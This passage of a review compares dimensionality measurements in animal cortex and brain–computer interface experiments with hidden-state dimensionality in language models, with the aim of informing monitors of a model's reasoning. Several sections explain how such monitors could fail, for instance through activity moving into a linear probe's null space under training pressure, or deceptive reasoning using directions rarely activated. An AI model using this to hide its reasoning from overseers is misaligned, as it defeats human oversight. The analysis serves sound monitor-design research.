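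When the monkeys made mistakes on the recall test, the dimension of the neural activity dropped, even though a classifier could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. The drop came from the neurons' mixed selectivity for combinations of object, order and test. A monitor with one probe for each object would not have detected the errors. But monitoring the dimension instead would have been impractical, because the researchers had to combine many trials to calculate it.

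### Why the counts differ

The numbers are hard to compare, because each study counts something different.

| Recording | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque motor cortex, about 66 units (Gallego and colleagues) | Variance in a preset number of components | 73% in 12 dimensions |
| Rat entorhinal cortex, 149 grid cells (Gardner and colleagues) | Leading components, then the shape within them | Six embedding, two intrinsic |
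| Monkey prefrontal cortex, 237 neurons | Sortings that a linear classifier can perform | 24 of a possible 24 |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 10,000 neurons (Stringer and colleagues) | Variance that repeats across showings | Falls as 1/n, with no clear cut-off |
| Mouse cortex, one million neurons (Manley and colleagues) | Growth of dimension with neuron count | Half the variance in 16, total still rising |

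The 12 dimensions found in motor cortex are called "low" relative to the number of recorded units, while the 24 found in prefrontal cortex are called "high" because that equals the number of conditions.

Perich argued in September 2026 that the two sets of findings probably do not conflict. He imagines a recording of 1,000 neurons in which it takes 900 principal components to reconstruct the activity relevant to behaviour. The embedding dimension is high, but the states could still lie on a simple curved surface within the 900 dimensions. He compares this to a printed page folded into a paper crane. On this view, the useful definition of dimensionality depends on the purpose, just as finding the crane's wings requires the three-dimensional shape but reading the text requires the flat sheet.

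A low intrinsic dimension is little help to a monitor that projects states linearly onto a few directions, because the surface the states lie on may bend through many more. A nonlinear monitor could follow the surface with fewer coordinates, but its designers would have to estimate the surface's shape from data. Nonlinear methods can distort shapes, so Bayones and colleagues warn that their results need validation.

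The tasks explain part of the difference. Perich notes that even motor cortex appears to use more dimensions when researchers sample a broad set of movements instead of point-to-point reaches, as the bound on task complexity would suggest. Stimuli can also reduce the number of dimensions. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, recorded from the sensory cortex of alert rats. Dimension grew in proportion to the number of neurons, but faster between trials than while the rats were responding to a stimulus. Studies that analyse only the moments after a stimulus will therefore tend to report fewer dimensions.

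Averaging over trials lowers the count further. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues explain that PCA captures every kind of variance, including the randomness of individual spikes, so researchers usually average or smooth the data first. Suppose a task moves the activity along one direction with a variance of 1, and the activity also varies from trial to trial in 20 other directions, with a variance of 0.2 in each. The participation ratio is about 14 on single trials. Averaging 50 trials divides the trial-to-trial variance by 50, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2. This reveals the true structure if the variation was noise, but if it reflected attention or a change of strategy, averaging has removed what a monitor might need to detect.

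Cross-validation avoids some of this loss because it removes noise without averaging it into the signal, but it also keeps only the activity that recurs when the stimulus is repeated. Manley and colleagues' extra dimensions are harder to handle because nobody yet knows what most of them represent. A monitor built to predict behaviour would keep the sixteen behaviour-related dimensions and discard half the variance. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* similarly criticises earlier work on vision for examining mostly the leading dimensions, which could not describe the whole code.

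Perich's argument leaves some disputes unsettled, including the one over how quickly the variances fall in mouse visual cortex. The two analyses use the same notion of dimension, so clearer definitions cannot reconcile their results, though better statistics can.

### How close the recordings come to reasoning

Most of these animals were reaching, navigating, looking at pictures or making a single choice. The experiments closest to reasoning test whether the brain reuses the same directions when an animal combines familiar steps in a new way or draws a conclusion it never learned directly.

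Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys on three tasks built from common parts. The pictures varied in shape between a bunny and a tee, and in colour between red and green. In one task the monkeys judged shape and looked towards one of two corners of the screen. In another they judged colour and looked towards one of the other two corners. In the third they judged colour but used the same two corners as in the shape task. The monkeys received no instruction when the task changed and had to work out the new task from their rewards.

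The researchers recorded 480 neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex and others in four more regions. A classifier trained to read colour from prefrontal activity in one colour task could also read it in the other, even though the monkeys' eye movements differed. A classifier for eye movements transferred between the two tasks that used the same corners. In the combined task, colour information appeared in the shared colour subspace about 63 milliseconds before movement information appeared in the shared movement subspace. On individual trials, the strength of the colour information predicted the strength of the movement information.

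This is probably the closest cortical parallel to what a monitor of reasoning would need, because each step has its own subspace and the subspaces keep their meaning when the steps are combined differently. However, the result depended on the region. Movement directions transferred in every region, but colour transferred only weakly and late in three of the other regions and not significantly in the striatum, a structure below the cortex. A probe trained there would have read colour well in the task it was trained on but failed in another. The choice of layer in a language model may matter as much as the choice of region did here. Tafazoli and colleagues tested for shared directions but did not estimate how many dimensions the activity used in total.

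Shared directions can take time to form. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* examined how neurons signalled which of two contexts applied for two sets of coloured stimuli. Early in learning, a neuron's preference in one set did not predict its preference in the other (a correlation of −0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a classifier trained on one set worked on the other. A monitor fitted early in learning would therefore have been fitted to a code that later changed.

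The shared code may also be absent when the task doesn't need it. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes a memory subspace in medial prefrontal cortex shared by different stages of a task. Greater overlap was associated with better performance, but the subspace did not appear when the animals received the stimuli passively.

Inference requires a subject to combine facts it learned separately. In *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, people and mice had to link sounds to outcomes through visual cues. In both species, hippocampal activity during the sounds differed between correct and incorrect inferences. The human data came from brain scans, which measure blood oxygen rather than the activity of single neurons. The comparison shows that neural activity can indicate whether an inference succeeded, but it does not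 measure how many dimensions that activity uses.

Benna and colleagues, in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), describe monkeys that learned a set of associations which the experimenters repeatedly reversed. Activity in prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus encoded several abstract variables at once, in a form that generalised to new examples. This form can represent three on-or-off variables in only three dimensions, and a flat boundary that separates the two values of one variable then works whatever the values of the other two. With mixed selectivity, a boundary learned on some combinations of values need not work on the rest.

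In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), Courellis and colleagues found the generalising kind of code in people. They recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients who had to infer which responses were correct after a hidden rule change. Of the regions they recorded, only the hippocampus encoded several task variables in this form, and only after the patients had learned to make the inference. The code looked similar whether patients had learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions. Most of the low-dimensional findings come from other brain regions, and this task required only a single inference among a few known possibilities. A model's chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens and introduce new quantities at any point, so even a stable three-dimensional code for this task would be weak evidence about how many dimensions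 a longer argument needs.

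## Brain–computer interfaces: whether the subspaces constrain activity and last

A recording shows which patterns of activity an animal produced, but not which others it could have produced. Researchers can test this with a brain–computer interface by rewarding a monkey for activity it does not normally produce.

In these experiments, electrodes record the activity of a population of neurons, and a program called a decoder converts it into the movement of a cursor on a screen. The Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) points out that nobody knows exactly how the brain converts activity into arm movements. With an interface, researchers choose the conversion and can change it. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a review of research on voluntary movement, notes that the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input. Other neurons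 can therefore affect the cursor only by changing the activity of the recorded ones.

The interface allows a causal test. Researchers change the decoder, which determines what the neurons' activity does, without manipulating the neurons themselves. They then see whether the monkey can produce the activity the new decoder requires. If it fails, the circuit probably can't produce that activity easily, although the monkey may also fail because it never happens upon the right patterns.

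### Learning inside and outside the manifold

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) trained two monkeys to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. A decoder controlled the cursor using the activity of 85 to 91 units in primary motor cortex, and the monkeys' hands barely moved.

Each day began with a calibration block of roughly 80 trials. The researchers counted each unit's spikes in bins of 45 milliseconds, put all the units on the same scale, and applied factor analysis. This method resembles PCA, but it separates the variation that units share from the variation peculiar to each unit. The model is

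u = Λz + noise

where u lists the activity of the roughly 90 units, z lists ten factors, and Λ holds the strength with which each factor influences each unit. The noise is independent for each unit. The columns of Λ span a ten-dimensional subspace that Sadtler and colleagues call the intrinsic manifold, although it is flat.

A Kalman filter then combined the ten factors with the cursor's previous velocity to set its new horizontal and vertical velocity. With this decoder, the monkeys hit nearly every target in about a second.

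The decoder had two steps, so the researchers could change it in two places. For a within-manifold change, they shuffled the ten factors before passing them to the Kalman filter. The monkey could still succeed with its usual patterns by using them for different targets. For an outside-manifold change, they shuffled the units before the factor analysis. The decoder then responded to combinations of units that did not normally vary together, so the monkey had to produce new patterns.

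For example, suppose the activity of two units always rises and falls together, and their sum moves the cursor to the right. A within-manifold change might make the same sum move the cursor upwards. An outside-manifold change might make the cursor depend on their difference instead. That difference is always zero in normal activity, so the cursor would not move until the monkey learned to raise one unit's activity without the other's.

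Some decoders are harder to use than others for reasons unrelated to the manifold, so Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change to the decoder. Both caused similar drops in performance at first and required similar changes in each unit's preferred direction of movement. Both also moved the plane of activity that controlled the cursor by a similar angle, which they put at 40 to 80 degrees.

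The monkeys then had several hundred trials to learn the new decoder. The researchers scored each session by how far performance recovered, from 0 for no improvement after the initial drop to 1 for a full return to normal. The monkeys generally regained good control in the 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, but performance mostly stayed poor in the 54 sessions with outside-manifold changes. The difference in scores was significant for each monkey. For one monkey, success rate alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.088), but the time to reach the target did.

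When the original decoder returned after a within-manifold change, the monkeys briefly performed worse, which suggests that they had learned something and had to undo it. They showed no such dip after an outside-manifold change. This comparison was significant for only one of the two monkeys.

The monkeys did learn a few of the outside-manifold decoders. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that the simple calibration task revealed too few of the patterns the circuit could produce, so some decoders classed as outside the manifold were really inside it. Their estimates of the number of dimensions varied from 4 to 16 across days, although using ten dimensions worked nearly as well as using the best estimate for each day. Misclassified decoders would have made the two conditions look more alike, so they cannot explain the difference between them.

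A later study by Matthew Golub and colleagues found that the monkeys learned the within-manifold decoders by keeping a fixed repertoire of activity patterns and assigning them to different movements, although this was not the best strategy available. The Simons Foundation describes this reuse as neural "recycling".

The constraint may come from the inputs to motor cortex rather than from its own wiring. A monkey could learn a new decoder by re-aiming, which means intending a different movement, such as one to the left because that now moves the cursor up. If the commands that reach motor cortex from other areas vary in only a few ways, its activity will too, even if its wiring would allow much more. The experiment shows that some patterns are hard to produce, but not whether the inputs or the wiring make them hard.

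### Days of practice and the order of states

Sadtler and colleagues thought the monkeys might learn outside-manifold decoders over several days. Emily Oby and colleagues confirmed this in 2019 by training monkeys gradually over days. The monkeys learned to control such decoders, and new patterns of activity appeared as they learned. The subspace therefore limits learning within a day much more than learning over a week.

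Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, tested whether the order of states is also hard to change. If a movement takes the activity through states A, B and C, reversing the activity means going through C, B and A. The monkey has already produced all three states, so unfamiliarity with them couldn't explain a failure. The researchers used an interface to challenge monkeys to violate the natural time courses of activity in motor cortex, including by reversing them, and the monkeys could not do it.

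In a commentary on the experiment, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) concludes that these time courses cannot change rapidly. They might still change with long practice, given what happened with outside-manifold decoders.

Almani and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers also disturbed activity directly, using light to stimulate the frontal cortex of mice preparing to lick in one of two directions. Activity along the axis that separates the two choices then either returned quickly to where it had been or switched to the other choice. This suggests that the circuit pulls activity towards a few preferred states.

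These results lend some support to monitors that follow the path of a model's hidden states. If a network produces its states in a fixed order, an unusual order could be a warning sign even when each state looks ordinary. However, although a transformer's architecture fixes the order of its layers, a user can insert any sentence at any point in the text. The states can therefore change from token to token in ways that have no parallel in the neural activity during a monkey's reach.

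All these experiments concern movement, but Sadtler and colleagues speculate that the same principle applies to thought. Combining familiar ideas in a new way might use patterns inside the manifold of the relevant brain areas, while a wholly new idea might need patterns outside it. They did not test this. If it is true, a monitor limited to the usual subspace would work least well on a model's most original reasoning.

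### Activity that leaves the output unchanged

An interface also lets researchers identify exactly which activity has no effect. A decoder that converts ten factors into two velocities has eight dimensions along which the factors can change without moving the cursor. *Constraints on neural redundancy* defines them with a matrix B that has two rows and ten columns. Leaving aside the smoothing over time, the velocity is v = Bz. If a change y satisfies By = 0, then

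B(z + y) = Bz

and the cursor moves exactly as before. Such changes make up the output-null space. The two remaining dimensions, perpendicular to it, are output-potent because they determine the velocity.

In a simpler case, suppose the cursor's speed is z₁ + z₂. Raising z₁ by 5 and lowering z₂ by 5 leaves the speed unchanged, but raising both by 5 increases it by 10. Both changes are the same size, so we cannot tell from the size of a change whether it will affect the output.

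The separate directions that Kaufman and colleagues found for preparing and executing a movement fit this description. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) describes their 2014 experiment, in which monkeys saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it. In Kaufman and colleagues' account, preparatory activity can be strong without moving the muscles because its effects cancel out before they reach them. The standard explanation was that preparatory activity was a version of movement activity too weak to start the movement.

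Lebedev argues that this account appears to contradict some earlier results. The brain also has other ways to separate preparation from movement. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* describes one, a brainstem switch that prevents rapid eye movements until it is time to make them.

Without an interface, researchers have to estimate which dimensions are output-null. For instance, *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* defined movement dimensions as those that best matched activity in the nuclei that drive licking, and treated dimensions perpendicular to them as null. An error in estimating the movement dimensions would therefore also cause an error in the null dimensions.

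*Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review, describes output-null factors that do not directly drive movement but are essential to the overall computation.

Every linear probe also has a null space. When a probe computes one score from a 4,096-entry hidden state, the state can change greatly along 4,095 dimensions without affecting the score, and some of those changes may affect the model's answer.

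### How activity changes over weeks

A decoder that works today may fail next month because the electrodes have shifted and pick up different neurons, or because the neurons' own responses have changed.

In *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity*, Xia, Marks and colleagues (2021) imaged the visual cortex of nine mice about once a week for five to seven weeks, while the mice watched the same 30-second film clip 30 times per session. The neurons fired at much the same moments of the film every week, but the strength of their firing changed, so their responses resembled those of the first week less and less. The researchers could still extract one coordinate from the whole population that tracked the time in the film and remained stable. Most of the weekly change was perpendicular to the direction that encoded the film.

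*Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017) reports a similar contrast in mice that ran a virtual maze over a month. The neurons that carried information about the maze changed over weeks, but the information in the whole population was stable for over a week.

Some neurons change much less. Researchers recorded continuously from the motor cortex and striatum of rats for several weeks and found that the activity of single neurons was stable during well-practised movements. Changes in irrelevant details of the behaviour could explain the small drift they saw. How soon a decoder fails may therefore depend on the brain region and on how consistently the animal behaves.

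Learning a new task can also alter the activity behind an old one. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had monkeys use a familiar decoder, learn a new one, and then return to the familiar one. After the return, the monkeys used the familiar decoder as well as before, but their neural activity was better suited to the new decoder than it had been before they learned it. Losey and colleagues call this a memory trace, and performance alone would not have revealed it. Similarly, fine-tuning a language model on a new task might change the activity its monitor relies on without changing the model's scores on old tasks.

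### Aligning an old decoder to new recordings

Alignment can make an old decoder usable again. This relies on the same behaviour producing much the same low-dimensional path each time, even if the electrodes pick up different neurons. Gallego and colleagues found some support for this in a 2018 study of motor cortex. The leading components and their activity were well preserved even when calculated from only 60% of the recorded units.

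Suppose researchers built a decoder in January for a monkey that reaches towards eight targets, and want to use it in June. They can align the two recordings with canonical correlation analysis (CCA):

1. In January, they use PCA to reduce the activity at each moment to ten coordinates, and train a decoder to convert these into the velocity of the hand.
2. In June, the monkey makes the same reaches. The researchers apply PCA to whichever neurons they can now record, which gives ten new coordinates. The new axes need not correspond to the old ones.
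3. They pair up the moments. If row 40 of the January table X describes the activity 200 milliseconds into a reach to the left, so does row 40 of the June table Y.
4. CCA finds a weighted sum of the January coordinates and a weighted sum of the June coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has ten pairs. The weights form two matrices, M_X and M_Y.
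5. They convert the June coordinates into January's axes with Y′ = Y M_Y M_X⁻¹. Multiplying by M_Y gives the shared coordinates, and multiplying by the inverse of M_X converts those into January's coordinates.
6. They apply the January decoder to Y′ without retraining it.

A two-dimensional example shows how much alignment can matter. In January, a reach to the right gives the coordinates (1, 0) and a reach upwards gives (0, 1). In June, PCA happens to turn the axes by 90 degrees, so a reach to the right gives (0, 1) and a reach upwards gives (−1, 0). Without alignment, the January decoder would classify the rightward reach as upward and the upward reach as leftward, and it would get all eight targets wrong. Alignment would correct all eight, because the June activity contains the same information along different axes.

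Real recordings also lose information and pick up noise, but the benefit is still large. Gallego and colleagues (2020) studied monkeys that performed a reaching task for up to two years. Decoders that used the recorded neurons directly became substantially less accurate over that time, while decoders that used aligned activity remained reliable. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, extended the method to two people who imagined reaching towards targets over 1,106 and 871 days. They compared every pair of days and found stable subspaces in parietal cortex, which is further from the muscles than the areas in earlier studies.

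Pairing the moments requires researchers to know what the animal was doing. Degenhart and colleagues avoided this in 2020 by using factor analysis. They compared how strongly each factor influenced each electrode's signal before and after a change, then found the rotation that best aligned these influences for the electrodes whose signals had stayed the same. Monkeys regained control of the cursor after sudden, severe disruptions to the recordings, although the method had no information about where they meant to move it. The method needs some electrodes to remain stable.

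Alignment can also work across animals. Safaie and colleagues found in 2023 that low-dimensional activity is similar across monkeys, and across mice, when the animals behave similarly. After alignment, a decoder trained on one animal could predict the movements of another.

All these methods need data from the new day or the new animal, and all the tests used the same or similar behaviour. CCA can also find spurious matches. With ten coordinates and just eleven paired moments, it would almost always find perfect correlations between two unrelated recordings. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy on trials they did not use for the alignment. Even then, success shows only that the recordings share enough activity for the decoder to work, and other activity may have changed completely.

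### What a monitor designer can infer

A language model avoids some of these difficulties. While its weights stay fixed, its units stay the same from day to day, so a monitor has no electrode drift to correct for. If a developer retrains the model, running the old and new versions on the same prompts gives paired hidden states that can be used to align the two versions without labels. But if deceptive reasoning uses directions that ordinary prompts barely activate, an alignment fitted on those prompts could be excellent on average and still be poor for the activity the monitor needs to detect. Moving a monitor to a different model raises further problems.

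The bigger difference is that a language model gains nothing from an accurate monitor. Sadtler and colleagues' monkeys received juice when the cursor hit the target, so learning pushed their activity towards whatever the decoder could use. Patients who may one day rely on such interfaces will also benefit when the interface decodes their intentions correctly. If a developer penalises a language model during training whenever the monitor flags it, training will favour any activity that keeps the monitor's score low. This could improve the reasoning, or it could move the same bad reasoning into the monitor's null space, where it doesn't affect the score.

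The finding that monkeys could not leave a subspace within a day is weak evidence that a model could not leave one under this pressure. The monkeys' cortex had a few hundred trials to change, whereas training can adjust every weight in a model over millions of examples. The closest parallel in cortex is the experiment in which monkeys practised for days, and the new patterns did appear in that experiment.

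## Measurements in language models: how many dimensions reasoning uses

Published counts for language models range from about five dimensions to about 500. As with cortex, much of the variation comes from differences in which states the researchers pooled and what they counted as a dimension.

### Within one answer

In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Yanbiao Ma and colleagues measured reasoning as models wrote it out. They tested open models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from one category of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and each model wrote one answer per question, up to 15,000 tokens long. The researchers recorded the hidden state of each generated token at every layer, so an answer of 1,000 tokens gave 1,000 points per layer.

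The researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of each answer's points with a nearest-neighbour method that uses 20 neighbours per point, where TwoNN uses two. The estimate fell from layer to layer and often settled below ten, even though the points lay in spaces with up to several thousand axes. Newer models reached low values more consistently than older or weaker ones.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same method to the models' vocabularies. Every token enters a model as a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding, and the dimension of the full set of embeddings was close to the width of the model. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models have room for many dimensions but use few of them to reason. But the two sets of points also differ in other ways, since a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unrelated words, while an answer is a sequence of connected states about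 one question. A control experiment provides better evidence. The researchers replaced the questions with weakly structured prompts and report that these did not produce the same stable, compact manifolds.

A monitor designer cannot learn from an estimate for one answer whether different answers use the same dimensions. If 100 answers each used a different set of ten dimensions, together they could use 1,000, and a ten-dimensional monitor could not track them all.

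Ma and colleagues came closer to answering this question by dividing their prompts into thirteen question types and adding the types one at a time. The dimension rose as the questions became more varied, as the simple-task explanation predicts. It rose more slowly in models whose vocabularies had a higher dimension. But the paper defines the dimension separately for each answer and then combines the estimates. If the researchers used that definition here, the rise means that the added types produced more complicated answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers used new directions.

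### Compact reasoning and good reasoning

A low dimension did not mean better reasoning. Some of the models with the most compact activity performed no better than models with less compact activity, or performed worse. Ma and colleagues argue that a path can be compact because the model has focused on what matters, or because its activity has collapsed and carries little information. To tell these apart, they calculate an "information volume":

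V = ½ [log(1 + dσ₁²) + log(1 + dσ₂²) + …]

Here d is the width of the model, and σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the variances of one answer's states along its principal components. The volume is near zero if the state barely moves, and grows when the state varies widely along many directions. They then combine three quantities into a "reasoning health" score:

H = log(D_world) × V / exp(0.1 × D_stim)

D_world is the dimension of the vocabulary and D_stim is the dimension of the answers. Doubling the volume doubles the score. Raising D_stim from 8 to 12 cuts the score by a third, while doubling D_world from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 10%. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, yet it ranked the models in nearly the same order as public reasoning benchmarks, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every benchmark.

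Model size could explain much of that agreement. The formula for V gives a wider model a larger value for the same variances, and a wider model has more directions to add up. Larger models also tend to do better on benchmarks. The researchers compared the full score with dimension alone and with dimension plus volume, but a comparison with parameter count would have been more informative.

The volume also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every number in every hidden state leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged but adds at most 0.7 to the volume for each direction in use. Ma and colleagues found that volume rises with depth and interpret this as the model amplifying relevant information. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that hidden states get larger with depth in three other language models. Larger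 activations alone could therefore produce some of the rise in volume.

The score also ranks whole models, so it does not monitor individual answers. A larger comparison gives little reason to monitor answers by dimension alone. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) measured dimension in 28 open models on multiple-choice questions. Within the Llama family, models with a lower final-layer dimension tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this relationship varied greatly between datasets. The relationship disappeared among models that beat the baseline accuracy.

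### Across many texts

Joshi and colleagues instead took one state per prompt, at the last token before the model answers, and estimated how many dimensions these states vary along from question to question. The estimates ranged from 5 to 37, in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. Adding worked examples to the prompt usually lowered the dimension at the last layer.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) instead measured six small models as they read Wikipedia passages, using the state at every token, about 1,800 per layer. The estimated dimension peaked at 19 to 22 with TwoNN and at 23 to 30 with the maximum-likelihood estimator, which uses more neighbours. The peak barely changed across models, although they ranged from 768 to 2,048 units wide. This agreement may partly reflect the method, because all six models read the same kind of text and supplied about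 the same number of states. The models were only reading, so these figures describe language processing in general, not reasoning.

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports the highest counts. Anderson collected more than 25,000 chains of thought from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. For legal reasoning, the count fell from 501 in the small model to 274 in the large one. For science it barely changed, from 237 to 235, and for mathematics it was 501 in both. Anderson describes legal reasoning as "crystallizing" with scale while science and mathematics stay "liquid".

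There are two reasons to doubt this interpretation. Three of the six counts are exactly 501, so the calculation may have had an upper limit near that value. If it did, the number of dimensions used for mathematics could have changed a great deal without affecting the count. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size is not the only difference between them.

Anderson's local estimates are more useful here. With the maximum-likelihood method, they gave an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 in every domain and at both model sizes. Capturing the same activity in a flat subspace took hundreds of dimensions. Because of this gap, which Perich's paper crane illustrates, a monitor of ten principal components could miss much of the activity.

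| Study | States pooled | Measure | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Successive tokens of one answer | Nearest neighbours | Often under 10 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Last token of many multiple-choice prompts | Nearest neighbours | 5 to 37 |
| Mabrok | Every token of Wikipedia passages | Nearest neighbours | Peaks of 19 to 30 |
| Anderson | Chains of thought, by subject | Nearest neighbours | About 20 to 25 |
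| Anderson | Chains of thought, by subject | Components for 95% of variance | 235 to 501 in law, science and mathematics |

### At one step of the reasoning

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, evaluate nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", with up to 31 operations. The model had to solve the operations in a fixed order and format, which lets researchers compare many chains of thought at the same step. It answered correctly 99% of the time with a chain of thought, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

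At a late-middle layer, TwoNN and the participation ratio both stayed around ten for the whole chain of thought. Because TwoNN is a local measure and the participation ratio is a global one, their agreement suggests that the states at each step lay close to a flat subspace, unlike those in Anderson's study. The limited number of examples probably did not lower the participation ratio much. The researchers' main dataset had 256 expressions, and the finite-sample formula from the opening section would correct a measured value of 10 to only about 10.4.

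Chun and colleagues also measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the states where a given operation came out true from those where it came out false. They projected the states onto random subspaces and calculated the smallest number of dimensions in which the two groups could still be separated. They define manifold capacity as two divided by this number. If the groups stay separable in very few random dimensions, the operation's result is a prominent feature of the activity.

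The capacity for each operation rose sharply just before the model wrote the result and then fell almost to chance. It rose again, though less, when a later operation needed that result. The same pattern appeared when the model had to write asterisks in place of the values it was combining, so the model was not simply preparing to write those values down. The pattern also appeared in a task where the model read a paragraph about an applicant and decided whether the person met a set of criteria. Other models showed it too, including some that were less accurate.

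A linear probe trained at each position could still read the old result with over 90% accuracy while the model computed the next two operations. So a probe can succeed by reading either a leftover record of an earlier step or the values the model is currently combining. A monitor would have to distinguish these to detect an error as it happens.

The inputs to an operation lay along two directions that stayed much the same from one operation to the next, but the direction for the result changed. It also differed between when the model computed the result and when it reused it. Activity could therefore have ten dimensions at every step without staying in the same ten. These puzzles all had the same structure, and open-ended reasoning may well vary more.

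### When the question changes the shape

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can rearrange the same facts for different questions. The prompts described three people and a date for each, then ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

The method starts from a proposed shape. If dates form a circle, for example, 31 December should be close to 1 January, and each date should be furthest from the date half a year away. The method searches for a linear projection of the hidden states, usually into three dimensions, in which the distances between points match those on the proposed shape. It then checks the match on new examples.

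The states at the end of the prompt formed a circle of dates when the question was who came first, and separate clusters when it was who was born in a particular season. Years of the twentieth century lay along a half-circle, and how often people did something lay along a line with logarithmic spacing. For most tasks, the same shape fit best across three model families and across Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The fit was much worse when the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, so the method was not simply finding whatever shape they proposed.

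The experiment shows that the arrangement of states inside a small subspace can depend on the question. A probe that divides the circle of dates into two halves would measure something different once the states had moved into four clusters. The experiment does not show how many dimensions the activity used in total, because the method keeps only the few that fit the proposed shape.

### Why the layer profiles disagree

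Researchers also disagree about how the dimension changes through a model's layers. In 2025, Emily Cheng and colleagues described a high-dimensional phase in the middle layers, which they linked to abstract linguistic processing. Mabrok found a similar rise and fall. Ma and colleagues found that the dimension declines with depth. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that it dips in the middle layers.

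Part of the disagreement comes from where in each layer the researchers measured activity. Joshi and colleagues compared the output of each MLP with the residual stream after that output had been added. Across layers, the number of dimensions clearly rose and then fell in the MLP outputs, but it changed more smoothly in the residual stream. This makes sense because the residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs, so a burst of varied activity in one layer is only a small part of it.

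The measured dimension also depends on which tokens are used. If every prompt ends with "Answer:", the last token's state is identical across prompts at the input, so its dimension is zero. The state can vary only once attention brings in information from the question, so the dimension must rise in the early layers. Zhang and colleagues instead pooled the newest token at every step as a model solved school mathematics problems. Those tokens are different words, so their states already vary at the input.

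Zhang and colleagues argue that the middle layers strip away the particular words and keep the relations between them. They tested this with sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. In the middle layers, states for the same pattern were more alike across the two vocabularies, and a probe trained on one vocabulary worked better on the other. The words themselves were harder to decode there. This would explain a dip in the number of dimensions in the middle layers when the pooled states come from many different words.

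Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection to these profiles. They prove that a layer cannot raise the true intrinsic dimension of the states it receives, as long as there is a limit to how much it magnifies small differences. Such a layer can bend, stretch or flatten a sheet but cannot turn it into a solid block. They conclude that the rise in many published profiles cannot be a rise in true dimension.

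This conclusion needs a qualification for language models, because the theorem covers everything a layer receives, including the states at all token positions. A single token's state can gain dimensions through attention, as in the "Answer:" example, even though the states of all tokens together do not. Schulte and Rügamer's second argument avoids this difficulty. Texts consist of separate tokens, so any collection of texts gives separate points, which strictly have dimension zero. Any larger number describes how the points appear at some chosen scale.

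To find out what the estimates track instead, they examined three models' internal states at the last token of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Through the early layers, the distances between states all grew by similar amounts. If a state's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 2, and both distances grow by 10, their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1. Nearest-neighbour methods give higher dimension estimates when this ratio is closer to one, so the spreading raises the estimate.

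The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly variance is spread over the principal components. The hump may therefore reflect the number of flat dimensions more than the number of intrinsic ones. It would still help someone designing a linear monitor, who needs to know how many directions the activity spreads over.

### Low dimensions from a random path

Even a path with no structure can look low-dimensional. In a random walk, each step goes in a random direction from wherever the last one ended. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed that if the walk is long and the space has very many dimensions, the share of variance along the k-th principal component is about

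6 / (π²k²)

The first component holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first five hold about 89%, although every step of the walk went in a new direction. The participation ratio of such a walk is only 2.5.

PCA gives this result because a walk's slow drift contributes more variance than its individual steps. States near the start are close to one another and far from those near the end, so one direction from start to end accounts for most of the variance. The next component separates the middle of the walk from its two ends. Plotting these two components against each other gives a smooth arc that looks like an orderly computation.

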